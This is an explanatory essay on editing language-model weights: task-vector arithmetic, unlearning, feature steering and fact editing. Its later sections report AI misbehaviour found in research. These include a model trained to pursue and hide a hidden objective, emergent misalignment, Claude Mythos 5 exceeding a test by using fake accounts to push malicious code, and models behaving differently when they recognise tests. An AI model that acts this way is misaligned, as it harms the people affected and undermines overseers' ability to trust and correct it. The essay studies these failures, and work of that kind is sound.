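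Adding task vectors makes most sense when the specialist models already exist, share a well-trained base model and do clearly different jobs. It is then worth trying for an afternoon, particularly if the model is large or the team has the specialists' weights but not their training data. Anyone trying it should start with a plain sum or average, use TIES if the specialists seem to conflict, and test every skill separately, including refusals, because a good average score can hide the loss of one skill.

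If the skills are similar, the model is small, or a 10% loss would matter, distillation or joint training is usually worth the extra computing. Keeping the specialists separate is even safer when users' requests are easy to sort by subject. If one specialist already does well on everything the team needs, merging it with others may only make it worse.

A merge can also be a starting point for training. For example, the city government of Rio de Janeiro released Rio 3.5 Open 397B in 2026. According to the documentation that *ACLArena* cites, its developers merged two existing models and then trained the result by distillation from a stronger one.

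## Does subtracting a task vector remove a behaviour?

Suppose a developer wants a language model to stop writing insults. Task vectors offer an odd way to do it. The developer trains a copy of the model to write more insults, takes the difference between the copy's weights and the original's, and subtracts that difference from the original:

θ_new = θ − λτ

The developer then deletes the insulting copy, which is no longer needed. Unlike rollback, subtraction is meant to preserve everything else the model has learned. It also needs only examples of the bad behaviour, which are often easier to collect than examples of what the model should do instead.

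### Why this might work

When the weights change only slightly, the loss on any task changes roughly in proportion. If g is the gradient of that loss, then

L(θ − λτ) ≈ L(θ) − λ(τ · g)

where τ · g means multiplying the matching entries of τ and g and adding the products. Fine-tuning lowers the loss on its own task by moving the weights against the gradient, so τ · g is normally negative for that task. Subtracting τ therefore raises the loss, and the model gets worse at writing insults. For an unrelated task, such as translation, τ · g should be close to zero, so the loss should stay about the same.

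This estimate ignores curvature, which is the change in the gradient as the weights move. The largest part of the resulting error grows with λ², so doubling λ doubles the intended effect but roughly quadruples the error.

The earlier two-weight network, which multiplies its input by both weights in turn, shows this. Its base weights are (1.0, 2.0), so it outputs 2.0 for an input of 1. Suppose fine-tuning raises both weights by 0.4. The estimated drop in output from subtracting λτ is then 1.2λ.

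| λ | Estimated output | Actual output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.40 | 1.44 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| 2 | −0.40 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

At λ = 2, even the sign of the estimate is wrong.

Another reason for caution is that subtraction moves the model in the opposite direction from fine-tuning, to weights that no training run has visited. As fine-tuning moves the weights from θ to θ + τ, the training program keeps measuring the loss and corrects steps that make it worse. It has made no such corrections at the weights that subtraction produces.

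Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vector Bases*, used a similar expansion to limit the possible side effects. If λ is between 0 and 1, and fine-tuning on each task has reached a minimum of its loss, subtracting one task vector raises the loss on another task by at most

M × C × (3/2 + ε)

Here M is the greatest curvature of the other task's loss, C is the largest squared length of any task vector, and ε measures how much the vectors overlap. Shorter task vectors are therefore safer to subtract. The bound covers only side effects, so it does not guarantee that the unwanted behaviour will go away.

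### The first experiments

Ilharco and colleagues tried subtraction on CLIP with the same eight image tasks as for addition. They subtracted one task vector at a time, then measured accuracy on that task and on ImageNet, which served as the control. The table gives averages for the largest CLIP model.

| | Target tasks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.8% | 75.5% |
| Task vector subtracted | 19.0% | 72.9% |
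| Random vector | 60.9% | 72.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 3.9% | 16.3% |

The random vector had the same length as the task vector in every layer but hardly affected the target tasks, so the direction of the change matters as well as its size. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to raise its loss on the target task, removed the skill but badly damaged the model's other abilities.

The small loss on ImageNet is unimpressive because the team selected for it. They tried 21 values of λ and kept the largest one that preserved at least 95% of the original ImageNet accuracy. The experiment measured how far accuracy on the target tasks could fall within that limit.

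The comparison with gradient ascent is also a little unfair, because the strength of subtraction was adjustable while gradient ascent was applied in full. When the team moved CLIP only part of the way towards the gradient-ascent weights, the trade-off was better than with subtraction.

For text, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a language model from 2019, on highly toxic online comments. A separate program judged 1,000 samples from each model and rated 4.8% of the original model's as toxic, 57% of the fine-tuned model's, and 0.8% after subtraction. Subtraction raised perplexity on ordinary text only from 16.4 to 16.9, though they had again chosen λ to keep this rise within 0.5. Subtracting a random vector left both figures the same as the original model's. The more obvious remedy, fine-tuning on polite comments, left 1.8% of samples toxic and raised perplexity to 17.2.

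The effect was weaker in smaller models. In GPT-2 Small, toxic samples fell from 3.7% to 2.5%, a difference of 12 samples, which could easily be due to chance.

Subtraction also tends to work worst when a model already shows the behaviour strongly, which is when a developer would most want to remove it. After subtraction, accuracy fell furthest on tasks where fine-tuning had raised it most. A model that is already very rude has little to learn from rude comments, so its task vector contains little information about which way to move the weights. Ilharco and colleagues suggested using gradient ascent to make the task vector in such cases.

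### Better task vectors

If curvature causes much of the trouble, removing it should help. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this by applying ordinary task vectors to the linear approximation of CLIP, which has no curvature in its weights. This improved subtraction, although it had lowered accuracy for addition. Accuracy on the target tasks fell to 12.1%, compared with 18.0% in the real network, while ImageNet accuracy was nearly the same. Fine-tuning the linear version from the start reduced target accuracy to 7.9%.

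The linear version is slow to train. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning* (Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi, 2025) introduces a faster method, TaLoS, which fine-tunes only 1% to 10% of the weights, choosing those that have the least effect on the model's output. These are mostly the same weights whichever task is used to find them. Because the gradient for each of these weights is close to zero on every task, changing them should barely disturb other skills. The model can still learn a new skill because the weights' small effects can add up when training pushes them all in a useful direction.

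The table compares the methods on the largest CLIP model and on T5-Large, a language model. All figures are percentages, and a good edit has a low target score and a high control score.

| | CLIP, target | CLIP, control | T5, target | T5, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.5 | 75.5 | 51.7 | 45.7 |
| Ordinary task vector | 20.6 | 72.7 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
| Linear fine-tuning | 10.9 | 72.4 | 41.4 | 45.7 |
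| TaLoS | 10.7 | 73.6 | 37.2 | 45.7 |

On CLIP, TaLoS did about as well as linear fine-tuning while using a fifth of the time per training step and little more than a third of the memory. On T5, every method removed much less. Iurada and colleagues conclude that language tasks are inherently harder to subtract. T5's scores also started lower and had less room to fall, which may explain part of the gap.

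### When skills overlap

A developer can only remove a behaviour cleanly if the rest of the model doesn't depend on the same things. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, worked out when this holds for a transformer with a single layer. In their tasks, the right answer depends on which of two opposite patterns is more common in the input. The number α measures how similar the patterns of two tasks are, from 1 for identical to −1 for opposite. They considered the model

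θ_base + τ₁ + λτ₂

and asked which values of λ keep the first task and lose the second. If the tasks are unrelated (α = 0), any λ of zero or below works, although the possible harm to the first task grows with the size of λ. If they contradict each other, a moderate negative λ works. If they are aligned, the guarantee covers only weakly aligned tasks, and only values of λ from zero to a small positive number, so it doesn't cover subtraction at all.

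For unrelated tasks, λ = 0 counts as a success because this model never learned the second task. The theorem therefore supports the claim that subtraction is harmless in that case more strongly than the claim that it removes something a model already knows.

Li and colleagues illustrated the three cases with coloured digits that a model had to sort into odd and even. In the first task, colour gave the right answer 95% of the time. In the second, colour was useless, helpful or misleading, depending on the case. The last column of the table shows how an imaginary model would score on the second task if it looked only at colour and followed the first task's rule.

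| Second task | Best λ | First task | Second task | Colour alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | −0.6 | 95.0% | 50.3% | 50% |
| Aligned | 0 | 95.2% | 90.5% | 90% |
| Contradictory | −1.0 | 94.2% | 5.0% | 5% |

In all three cases, the edited model behaved almost exactly as if it used only colour. No value of λ could remove the colour rule and leave the first task intact, because the first task relied on that rule. With aligned tasks, it was best to subtract nothing.

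The same happens with text. The team trained Phi-1.5, a language model with 1.3 billion weights, on the first two Harry Potter books and *Pride and Prejudice*, then subtracted a task vector for the first Harry Potter book. The overlap between the model's continuations and the original text fell by 37% for that book, 35% for its sequel and 15% for *Pride and Prejudice*. The drop for the sequel might suit a developer who wants to remove everything by one author, but not one who wants to remove a single book.

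*Unmerge* (Tang, Tan and Khanna, 2026) presents a method that measures such overlaps before changing the model. It is designed to remove part of what a model learned in training, such as one category of images, without needing a separately trained copy. The method runs the model on examples to forget and examples to keep, and records the inputs that reach each layer. For each layer, it then looks for a small change to subtract that cancels the layer's learned response to the inputs to forget but has little effect on its response to the inputs to keep. This calculation takes less than a second.

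On image classifiers, the method improved a combined score for forgetting and retention by up to 24% over a method of similar speed. It can't separate a few randomly chosen training images from the images to keep, because both use the same directions in every layer. Researchers can see this from the measurements before they edit the model. Tang and colleagues have run only a preliminary test on a language model, which had 3 billion weights.

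### Side effects in a robot

Classifying a picture takes one step, but many tasks take hundreds, so small faults accumulate. If an edit leaves each of 100 steps with a 99% chance of success, and every step must succeed, the whole task succeeds only about 37% of the time.

In *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested subtraction on a model that controls a simulated robot arm. The model had learned ten skills, such as opening a drawer. For each skill, they subtracted a task vector with λ = 1 and then tried all ten skills 20 times each. In five cases, the target skill nearly disappeared, while the other skills kept on average 58% of their usual success rate. In three cases, the target skill resisted removal, two of them completely. In the remaining two, the target skill disappeared, but so did most of the others.

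The team then chose the best λ for each of the five removable skills and tested the edited models from new starting positions. The target skills failed in all 100 attempts. The other skills kept an average of 52% of their usual success rate, ranging from 78% for one edit to 4% for another. Every edit badly damaged at least one seemingly unrelated skill. The average angle between task vectors did not predict the damage.

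Hanson warned about this kind of side effect. The image experiments had suggested it would be much smaller, but ImageNet accuracy is an average over a thousand categories, so it could stay high even if the model lost a few of them. The robot tests measured every other skill separately.

Removing several skills did even more damage. When Wang and colleagues subtracted two task vectors together, at reduced strength, success on the remaining skills fell to 10%. With three or more, the robot could do nothing. Subtracting them one after another didn't help. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes a similar problem in language models, where damage builds up as a developer handles one removal request after another. A single subtraction is less likely than gradient ascent to go too far, because fine-tuning converges as its loss approaches a minimum,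 whereas gradient ascent can raise the loss indefinitely.

### Subtracting opposite fine-tunes

A task vector for insults contains more than insults. The fine-tuning data may also consist of short, badly punctuated comments about politics, and subtracting the vector would push the model away from all of that. A second fine-tune can cancel these extras. The developer trains one copy to show the behaviour and another to show its opposite, on the same questions and in the same format, and takes the difference:

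w = θ_with − θ_without

Suppose that training on flattering answers changes one weight by +0.3 because of the flattery and another by +0.5 because of the format. Training on frank answers changes the same weights by −0.3 and +0.5. Subtracting the second set of changes from the first gives (0.6, 0.0), which removes the effect of the format. In real fine-tunes, the effects of tone and format aren't confined to separate weights, but any change that both fine-tunes share still cancels.

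*Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used differences of this kind to adjust a model's writing style. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (Constanza Fierro and Fabien Roger, 2025) applied the idea to sycophancy and compared it with activation steering, which leaves the weights alone and adds a fixed vector to the numbers passing through the network while it runs. The weight changes often carried over better to situations unlike the training examples before they began to reduce the model's general abilities.

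They also used it to repair side effects of other training. Fine-tuning a model for a task can make it more sycophantic or less likely to refuse harmful requests. Subtracting the unwanted direction partly reversed these changes and kept the improvement on the task. OpenAI had no quick repair of this kind when it rolled back GPT-4o. Nobody has shown that subtraction would have worked on a model of that size and complexity, but trying it on a copy would have taken little compute.

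Fierro and Roger found preliminary evidence that developers could detect some harmful training by checking whether it moves the weights in a direction associated with malicious behaviour, even if the behaviour hasn't yet appeared in tests.

Subtraction may also remove faults that ordinary retraining leaves in place. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) deals with image classifiers whose training data contained a hidden trigger, a pattern that makes the model give a wrong answer. Further training on clean data didn't reliably remove the trigger. The task vector made from corrupted examples was almost at right angles to the weight change from clean training, so the two methods move the weights in quite different directions. However, a developer has to know what kind of corruption to look for in order to make such a vector.

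The same arithmetic can also weaken a model's safety training.

### Gone or only suppressed?

Ilharco's results suggest that subtraction doesn't erase what a model has learned. After the team subtracted the task vector for handwritten digits, the largest CLIP model recognised only 2.7% of them correctly. A model that couldn't tell digits apart would get about 10% right by chance. To score so far below that, the edited model must still have been distinguishing the digits and avoiding the right answers.

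A more direct test is to retrain the model briefly and see how fast the ability returns. Wang and colleagues did this with one of the robot's suppressed skills and concluded that subtraction had probably masked it in a quickly reversible way. One skill is weak evidence, and a robot that still has similar skills might learn a new one quickly too. The fairest comparison is therefore with a model that never had the skill. If the edited model learns it much faster, something must have survived the edit, as it did in the rats whose fear Nabavi's team switched off and on again.

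Other removal methods can also leave information in the weights. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained models on some of the facts that such methods had apparently removed, then tested them on other removed facts that could not be inferred from the first group. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy. The retraining had not taught them the facts they were tested on, so those facts must still have been in the weights.

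*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), by Bruce Lee and colleagues, shows that a model can behave almost as if it had never learned something and still retain a hidden ability. The researchers trained a model that knew some unwanted material to imitate one that had never seen it. The two then gave nearly the same answers, but the first regained the material much faster when retrained. When the researchers instead trained a new network from random weights to imitate the edited model, most of the hidden ability did not carry over. This method removes material more thoroughly than subtraction does, but takes far more computation.

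Suppressing a behaviour is arguably enough when only the developer holds the weights. Users can send the model text but can't retrain it, so an ability that would return after retraining may never cause a problem. A developer who wants a less sycophantic chatbot, for example, cares about how it answers and has no reason to mind if some capacity for flattery remains in the weights.

That reply depends on several conditions. Some developers let customers fine-tune models they can't download, and those customers could use fine-tuning to restore a removed behaviour. The developer's own later training could also restore it by accident, so the developer has to test for it again after every update. An unusual request might draw it out without any retraining, and experiments on subtraction have mostly used ordinary test questions. Anyone who steals the weights could also retrain the model to bring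 the behaviour back.

When a model's weights are published, how thoroughly a behaviour must be removed depends on what it is. Almost anyone can fine-tune a polite model to be rude, so removing the last traces of rudeness from the weights protects very little. Dangerous technical knowledge may be much harder to collect and teach from nothing. If a short round of training can recover it from the weights, a misuser still avoids most of that work. Requests to delete personal data are stricter still, since the person may object to the data being in the weights at all, even if the model never repeats it.

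## Do edits based on understanding do better?

Subtracting a task vector often unintentionally damages other skills. In principle, a researcher who knew which part of a network produced a behaviour could change that part and leave the rest alone. Researchers have tried this for steering a model's behaviour and for correcting single facts, both of which coarse methods can also do.

### Steering with internal features

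The numbers that a language model computes for each token as it runs are its activations. Any one of these numbers usually helps to represent many unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. Interpretability researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites the activations x as a sum of entries from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction, known as a feature, and each z measures how active that feature is. Training pushes nearly all the z values to zero for any given token. To label a feature, a person or another language model looks at the texts that make it active. If it is active mostly in posts about baseball, then adding more of its direction should make the model write about baseball:

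x_new = x + αd

The number α sets the strength. This is a form of activation steering. It is based on understanding because someone chose the direction for what it seems to represent.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared feature steering with prompting and fine-tuning. They used two of Google's language models, with about 2 and 9 billion weights, and tested two layers in each. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from existing lists of feature labels. Every method had to make the model bring a concept into its answers to ordinary requests. Another language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the request and for fluency, and the team combined the three:

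score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

An answer with marks of 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5, and an answer with any mark of 0 scores 0. A method therefore can't score well by making the model repeat "baseball".

| Method | What it does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds a written instruction to include the concept | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small adjustment to the activations | 0.741 |
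| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | Trains all the weights | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Trains a small add-on to the weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains a single direction | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Adds the average difference between activations with and without the concept | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Adds the labelled feature | 0.165 |

The best methods don't require anyone to know what a part of the network does. Prompting improved from about 0.71 to 1.07 with the larger model, while the features hardly improved.

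Poor labels explain some of this. Wu and colleagues noted that the automatic labels often describe single words and miss more abstract ideas. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) instead labelled features by matching their activity to the tags people had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums. With labels from several of the forums, feature steering did about as well as LoRA had done in AxBench. But they kept only the features that best matched a tag, so a developer who needs some other concept may not find a good feature for it. Prompting also did better with the new labels and stayed ahead. Jørgensen and Hansen regard feature steering as a kind of controlled damage, more useful for research than in products.

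*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) improved steering by training it to imitate prompting. Its method learns a direction and how strongly to apply it to each token. It beats prompting on AxBench's score, but AxBench measures few side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on the same two models and added tests of knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and refusal of harmful requests. No form of activation steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects overall.

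The table gives some of their results for the smaller model. All the figures are changes on the scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Imitating prompting, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

When the team gave the requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, the concepts mostly still appeared, but 11 of 13 methods reduced relevance more than they did in English. Steering methods that learned their directions through training generally had better trade-offs than those that took a direction from average activations or a labelled feature.

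These two benchmarks suit prompting because developers train models to follow instructions, and mentioning a topic is an easy instruction to follow. Fixing a fault by prompting can be harder; for example, OpenAI found that a new system prompt reduced GPT-4o's sycophancy but didn't eliminate it. The benchmarks also left out task vectors, which often outperformed activation steering in Fierro and Roger's experiments.

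### Changing single facts

Suppose a developer wants a model to believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, is a method that Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 for edits of this kind. It starts by looking for the place where the model retrieves the fact, in three runs:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and save all the activations.
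2. Run it again with random noise added to the numbers that represent "Eiffel Tower", so that it no longer answers "Paris".
3. Keep the noise, but put back the saved activations at one layer and one token. If "Paris" returns, that place matters for the fact.

Repeating the third run for every place pointed to the middle layers, and in particular to their feed-forward parts, which process each token separately. ROME treats a matrix of weights W in one of these parts as a lookup table. The activations for "Eiffel Tower" are a key k, and the table returns the value Wk. A short search finds a new value v* that makes the model answer "Rome", and ROME changes the matrix so that it returns v* for this key. In its simplest form, the change is

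W_new = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (k · k)

The full method also takes account of which keys are common, so as to disturb them less.

This formula also gives the side effects. For any other key q, the value changes by

(v* − Wk) × (k · q) / (k · k)

If q is at right angles to k, the edit has no effect on it. If the last factor is 0.01, q receives 1% of the change meant for the Eiffel Tower, which is probably harmless. But if 10,000 edits of similar size each leak 1% in random directions, the leaks add up to about √10,000 × 1% = 100%, as large as one full edit. If the leaks all point the same way, 100 edits are enough to reach that total.

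Later methods try to limit the leaks. MEMIT spreads each change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts in one pass. AlphaEdit samples keys whose values should stay the same and allows only edits that leave those values unchanged. However, *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) explains that a finite sample gives only approximate protection, so small leaks still accumulate.

Measurements of the damage vary widely. In *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026), two older language models had lost all their earlier ROME edits by the 25th edit, and their answers about unrelated facts no longer matched the original ones. MEMIT caused no such damage to one of the models in the same test. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that about 99% of ROME edits still held after 100 in a row in a different type of model, which fills in blanks over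 several passes instead of writing from left to right.

Some of the worst failures came from faulty code. *Rebuilding ROME* traced sudden collapses to irregularities in the original program and introduced a corrected version, r-ROME. According to the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), r-ROME made 5,000 consecutive edits without a collapse, whereas the original failed within 100. Even so, the model's scores on other language tasks slowly fell. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) found a similar problem with AlphaEdit, which lasted longer than other methods but eventually damaged the model's general abilities. In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), which tested medical facts, MEMIT clearly lowered general knowledge scores within 50 edits, while AlphaEdit was steadier.

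Coarse training can do the same job. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) describes putting new facts into stories and training the model to reason with them. The researchers added facts in five batches. The model's performance on earlier batches fell slightly, but its general knowledge score did not. Five batches are a much shorter sequence than 5,000 separate edits, so these results don't directly show which method holds up better over many updates.

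Stories may also help a model learn what follows from a new fact. For example, if the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it is in Italy, and a visitor to Paris can't climb it. Roi Cohen and colleagues tested such consequences in 2023 and found that editing the weights often failed to produce them. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked best.

ROME's success is also weaker evidence of understanding than it looks. Peter Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that the three-run search was almost no help in choosing the best layer to edit. An edit could work well in a layer where the search had found little sign of the fact. The search finds a place that affects the answer, but a developer who wants an edit without side effects also needs to know what else depends on that place.

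### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Understanding a model can be useful even to someone who never edits one by hand. In 2025, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether investigators could discover what was wrong with a model without being told (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*).

The researchers first gave a model a secret aim. They trained it on invented documents describing 52 quirks of reward models, the programs that score answers during training. One supposed quirk was giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even where it didn't belong. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of the quirks and to hide that it was doing so. It also exploited others that this training had never rewarded, so it had learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

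Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three that had the weights and the training data discovered the model's aim. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, and failed. The successful teams searched the training data, tried unusual prompts and used sparse autoencoders to look for suspicious features.

The exercise shows the value of access more clearly than the value of interpretability. A team that can search the training data may find the invented documents without looking inside the network. The researchers also found a method that relies only on the model's behaviour. They had trained the model not to reveal its hidden aim when answering as the assistant, but it often disclosed information about the quirks when they had it write the user's side of the conversation. In ordinary training, however, no documents spell out the hidden aim for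 an investigator to find, so evidence from inside the network could matter more there.

### Features behind broad misbehaviour

A second case began in early 2025, when Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security holes. The models unexpectedly started giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers an explanation. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find features that became more active after the fine-tuning, then steered with them to see which affected the misbehaviour. Strengthening the most important one, a "toxic persona" feature, made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. It is likely that the model had learned to imitate unpleasant characters in pre-training, and that bad code made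 it act like one in general.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four models with public weights. Steering with single features made normal models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and returned misaligned models almost to normal. The team then searched a million web documents for text that activated the features and found many stories about villains and domination.

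OpenAI's researchers found a coarse repair. Fine-tuning the misaligned models on a few hundred examples of ordinary good data removed the misbehaviour, even when the data had nothing to do with ethics. For one model that had learned to write insecure code, 120 examples of secure code brought measured misbehaviour to zero.

A developer could have tried that remedy without knowing about the feature. The feature added an explanation and sometimes an early warning, becoming active before the researchers' tests of sampled answers detected any misbehaviour. It can also help to check a repair. If a retrained model gives good answers but the feature is still unusually active, the developer has a reason to keep looking.

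### Knowing what to change

OpenAI's case shows the difference between two uses of understanding a network. Researchers can use what they know to make a change, as in ROME, or to learn which change is needed and whether it worked. The second use is like a doctor using a scan to find an infection and then prescribing an antibiotic that spreads through the whole body.

AxBench provides some direct evidence that a feature can be good for detecting a concept but poor for steering. Wu and colleagues tested each method on both tasks. When they used labelled examples to choose the best feature for each concept, that feature ranked a passage with the concept above one without it 92% of the time, close to the 93% for a language model that only read the text and the 94% for difference in means. But steering with the same features scored only 0.157 out of 2, slightly less than steering with the features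 that had come with labels.

Ranking passages is much easier than finding a hidden motive, since anyone can read the passage and check. But the comparison suggests that we can't judge how useful interpretability is for diagnosis from the weak record of edits. Combining the approaches may work better than using either alone. Developers could make the change with coarse training or subtraction, and use internal measurements to choose the target and check for anything left over. They should not train on those measurements, because a model trained to keep a feature's activation low may misbehave in a way the feature doesn't detect.

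### What tests can rule out

Behavioural tests do find serious faults. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5, with internet access, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

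Newer models behaved better in such tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether this is because of better training or because the models can recognise a test. If the models are recognising tests, the improvement may disappear in ordinary use.

Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for signs that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated a situation as a test without saying so. In 43% of the automated audit conversations, the tools connected such signs to a choice the model made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. On LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company barely estimates how much this changes behaviour, or in which direction. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or might play along with a scenario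 it considers fictional.

In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judged severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment very unlikely. It based this judgment on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, how it had trained the current models, and its assessment of those models. It listed as limitations that models might recognize tests more often than it believed, and that faults confined to particular situations might be harder to find.

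METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July. But their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough, which becomes a weaker reason as models improve. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

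METR's review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block or redact the review and did neither. METR's verdict counts against both sides of the argument about understanding. Anthropic has some of the world's best-known interpretability researchers and tests its models heavily, but METR still found the combined evidence too weak.

### Would broader testing be enough?

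Someone who prefers coarse methods can reply that the remedy is more and better testing. A test for sycophancy would have caught the faulty GPT-4o update without any knowledge of the model's internals. Betley's team discovered emergent misalignment by reading answers, and AISI discovered Mythos 5's intrusions by watching what it did. Even interpretability researchers check their labels by steering a model and seeing how it behaves.

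Testing can also be very broad. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which the company's models had broken into real systems during security tests. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Although the search covered many transcripts, it looked only for a kind of fault that people already knew about. Claude may also share blind spots with the models it reviewed.

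Test results alone have limits too, because they can't rule out rare failures. If a model passes all of n independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 30,000 tests, that is one failure in 10,000, so a service that handles a billion requests a day could have 100,000 failures a day. That rate may be tolerable if the failures are rude replies, but not if they are attempts to disable monitoring.

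The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. If a model detects tests and behaves differently in them, another million tests of the same kind add almost no evidence. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, or study records of real use, which contain fewer signs of a test. They can also suppress features inside the model that are linked to test awareness. When Anthropic's researchers did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. Steering a model this way has side effects of its own, so researchers also need to suppress unrelated features by the same amount for comparison. If misbehaviour rises only when they suppress the test-awareness features, the model's good results depended partly on detecting that it was being tested.
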